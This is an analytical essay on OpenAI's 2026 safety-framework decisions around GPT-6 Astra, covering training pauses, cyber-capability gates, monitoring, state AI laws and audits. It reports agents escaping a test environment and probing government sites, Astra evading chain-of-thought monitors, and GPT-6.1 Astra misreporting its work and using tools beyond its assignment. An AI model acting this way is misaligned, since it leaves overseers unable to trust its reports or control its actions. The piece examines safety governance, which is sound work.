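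Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it published a third version of the policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Time magazine reported that the new version dropped this unconditional pause. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now expects to delay development mainly if its leaders think both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange, it promised regular public risk reports, some with outside review.

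The argument for clauses like these is serious, but it applies only to misuse. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a careful company that withholds its own model prevents little harm and loses customers. But when a company's own model breaks out of a test environment, the harm is the same whether or not its competitors are careless too. OpenAI's condition about overall risk, if applied strictly, could prevent the company from loosening safeguards against such accidents.

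The clause also requires OpenAI to know whether a rival lacks comparable safeguards, which means knowing about the rival's monitoring, access controls and internal tests. Developers publish little about these, so OpenAI would either rarely be able to use the clause or have to use it on weak evidence.

### Less than four weeks for GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI slowed or stopped work several times in three months.

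| Date | Decision | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Pause some training for two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Stop work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter controls | Possible critical hacking ability |
| 28 August | Restart a large training run | New security requirements are in place |
| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards are sufficient |
| 25 September | Pause training again | An agent has escaped a test environment |
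| 28 September | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | It falls short on safety |

The August decision is the one most closely tied to a written rule. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires the company to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

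OpenAI then partially halted work on Astra. It had reached its conclusion the night before, and it announced the halt along with the controls under which some work could continue. This is a defensible reading of the rule, since OpenAI had now specified stricter controls. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, decided which work met it and judged the result. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

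OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that the model was Critical and argued that its safeguards were good enough for release. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In tests modelled on the July incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

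OpenAI also accepted some safeguards that would annoy customers. Monitors can pause or stop a task that looks suspicious, and the company expected them to interrupt some legitimate work at first. Uber's engineers faced a similar choice about false stops, and they restricted the car's braking.

However, one unseen safeguard, the monitoring of the model's chain of thought, got weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. Under the framework, this wasn't a reason to stop the launch, because good oversight is only one of several arguments a company can make that a model won't cause harm by itself. OpenAI could rely more on evidence that Astra behaved well.

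Some of that evidence depends on the monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If both models misbehaved in 100 tasks, and the monitors caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. This is less of a problem for the tests based on the July incident, because they recorded what the models did. OpenAI also saw the evasion mostly when it had asked for it. Still, the company released a more capable model that was harder to monitor. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* describes a launch video in which Astra formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game and booked a tennis court.

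### The cancelled launch

On 20 September, an AI agent that was supposed to look up information got around the network restrictions of its training environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI reported that its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that reviewers received it three minutes later. In July, the company had taken a week to learn of a break-in. OpenAI decided not to restart the agent's training run, and on 25 September it paused training of its newest models.

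Hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly over the summer while searching US government websites. One found access keys for Department of Education data, and another posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online without being asked. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents did not appear to have revealed anything confidential.

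Three days later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which would have looked good in a demo. But *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model hid the truth about what it had and hadn't done, and used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission. OpenAI could have presented it the next day at DevDay, its annual developer conference, and had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

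Gangwar, relaying the Wall Street Journal, calls this a cancellation, while Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) calls it a delay. OpenAI did not release a model under that name, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November, so customers waited only weeks for the next improvement. Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on deception.

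This is some of the best evidence that a safety team can stop a demo. After an April 2025 update made its model too flattering, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, and this evidence suggests it kept that promise.

The decision was also easier than it might have been. OpenAI had launched three other GPT-6 models that month, so it had plenty to show at the conference. It apparently hadn't told the public to expect GPT-6.1 Astra, so it didn't miss an announced date. The same decision would be much harder for a company whose only new product fails a week after the invitations go out.

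### The gate, the incidents or the pressure

The July pause was clearly a response to the break-in. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development only for Critical models, and the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower. The August delay was due more to the gate than to the break-in. Astra was not involved in the July incident, and OpenAI had defined the Critical level long before it had a model that might reach it. But the incident probably affected how strictly the company applied the rule, since many of the new controls corrected weaknesses that the break-in had exposed.

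The framework explains less about GPT-6.1 Astra because deception isn't one of the three capabilities that trigger its requirements, although evidence of deception can weaken the case for releasing a model that is dangerous in other ways. Jain spoke of a bar but didn't say publicly that the model had failed a particular written test. According to reports, OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, but the reports don't show whether they could have stopped the launch if the executives had disagreed. Without knowing that, outsiders can't tell whether the decision came from an independent check or from management's own caution.

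OpenAI was under a lot of outside pressure. In June the US government had asked it to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first and let officials approve customers one by one. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the July incident. The day before its president was due at a White House meeting on AI, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

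OpenAI also faced pressure not to pause. President Trump had said days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Investors were disappointed that OpenAI's revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that Anthropic had just argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic did less than OpenAI, although it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

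Staff may have influenced the pause as much as officials did. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without it. Several senior safety staff had already left. The risk of resignations gives a safety team authority that is not written into any framework, but the team loses that authority once its most cautious members have left.

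When OpenAI announced the August pause, some internet users doubted that safety was the real reason. They suggested that developers might start blaming safety for training runs that were going badly, since outsiders can't tell the difference. A bad training run seems unlikely for Astra, which OpenAI released within four weeks with much better results than its predecessor. It is harder to rule out for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the public has never been able to use it.

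The gate seems to have given OpenAI a reason to slow down in August, and the incidents made it more willing to act on its test results. Outside pressure probably affected the timing of the announcements more than it affected the findings. A delay in a year with no break-in and no White House meeting would be better evidence that the gate works by itself.

### What governments and auditors can check

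Governments now set some requirements too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match this law and the European Union's code of practice. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028.

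Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. With this deadline, the companies are putting into practice the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments they signed in September.

| Requirement | How far it reaches unseen safeguards |
|---|---|
| SB 53: published framework | Only those the company has chosen to describe |
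| SB 53: protection for employees | Any that an employee knows are missing |
| RAISE Act: incident reports in 72 hours | Indirectly, after a failure the company has noticed |
| SB 315: annual audits from 2028 | Directly, if auditors can test the systems |
| White House accord: safety teams and auditors | Unclear until minimum standards exist |

A published framework can cover unseen safeguards if the company must follow it. In California, a developer that writes that it monitors every evaluation and then skips some may have broken the law. But this rule also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because one that writes only that it monitors "as appropriate" has promised almost nothing.

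Incident reports have a similar weakness. The time limit starts when a company learns of an incident, so a developer with good monitoring has to report incidents that another developer would never notice. OpenAI could have met a 72-hour deadline in July despite learning of the break-in so late. The reports may still help, because a company that expects to explain an incident to a regulator has a reason to find out why nobody noticed it sooner.

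Audits could reveal more than public descriptions do. The public description of OpenAI's monitoring in June would not have revealed which evaluations the monitoring left out, but an auditor who compared a list of evaluations with the monitoring records might have found the gap. If a developer ran 400 evaluations a year and failed to monitor 20 of them, an auditor who read only the monitoring policy would find none of the 20. Checking ten evaluations at random would give the auditor about a 40% chance of finding at least one, and checking 55 would raise the chance to 95%.

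The accord leaves open which kind of audit the companies will buy. They must hire auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. A company could therefore choose its auditor, and agree on what the auditor may see, before anyone has settled what the auditor should look for. The accord also leaves open whether the new safety teams can stop a launch or only comment on it.

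None of these measures requires developers to get outside approval before a launch. An annual audit can improve safeguards that carry over between models, such as monitoring and access controls, but it comes too late to hold back a particular model. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within 11 weeks of each other, and held back another model in between.
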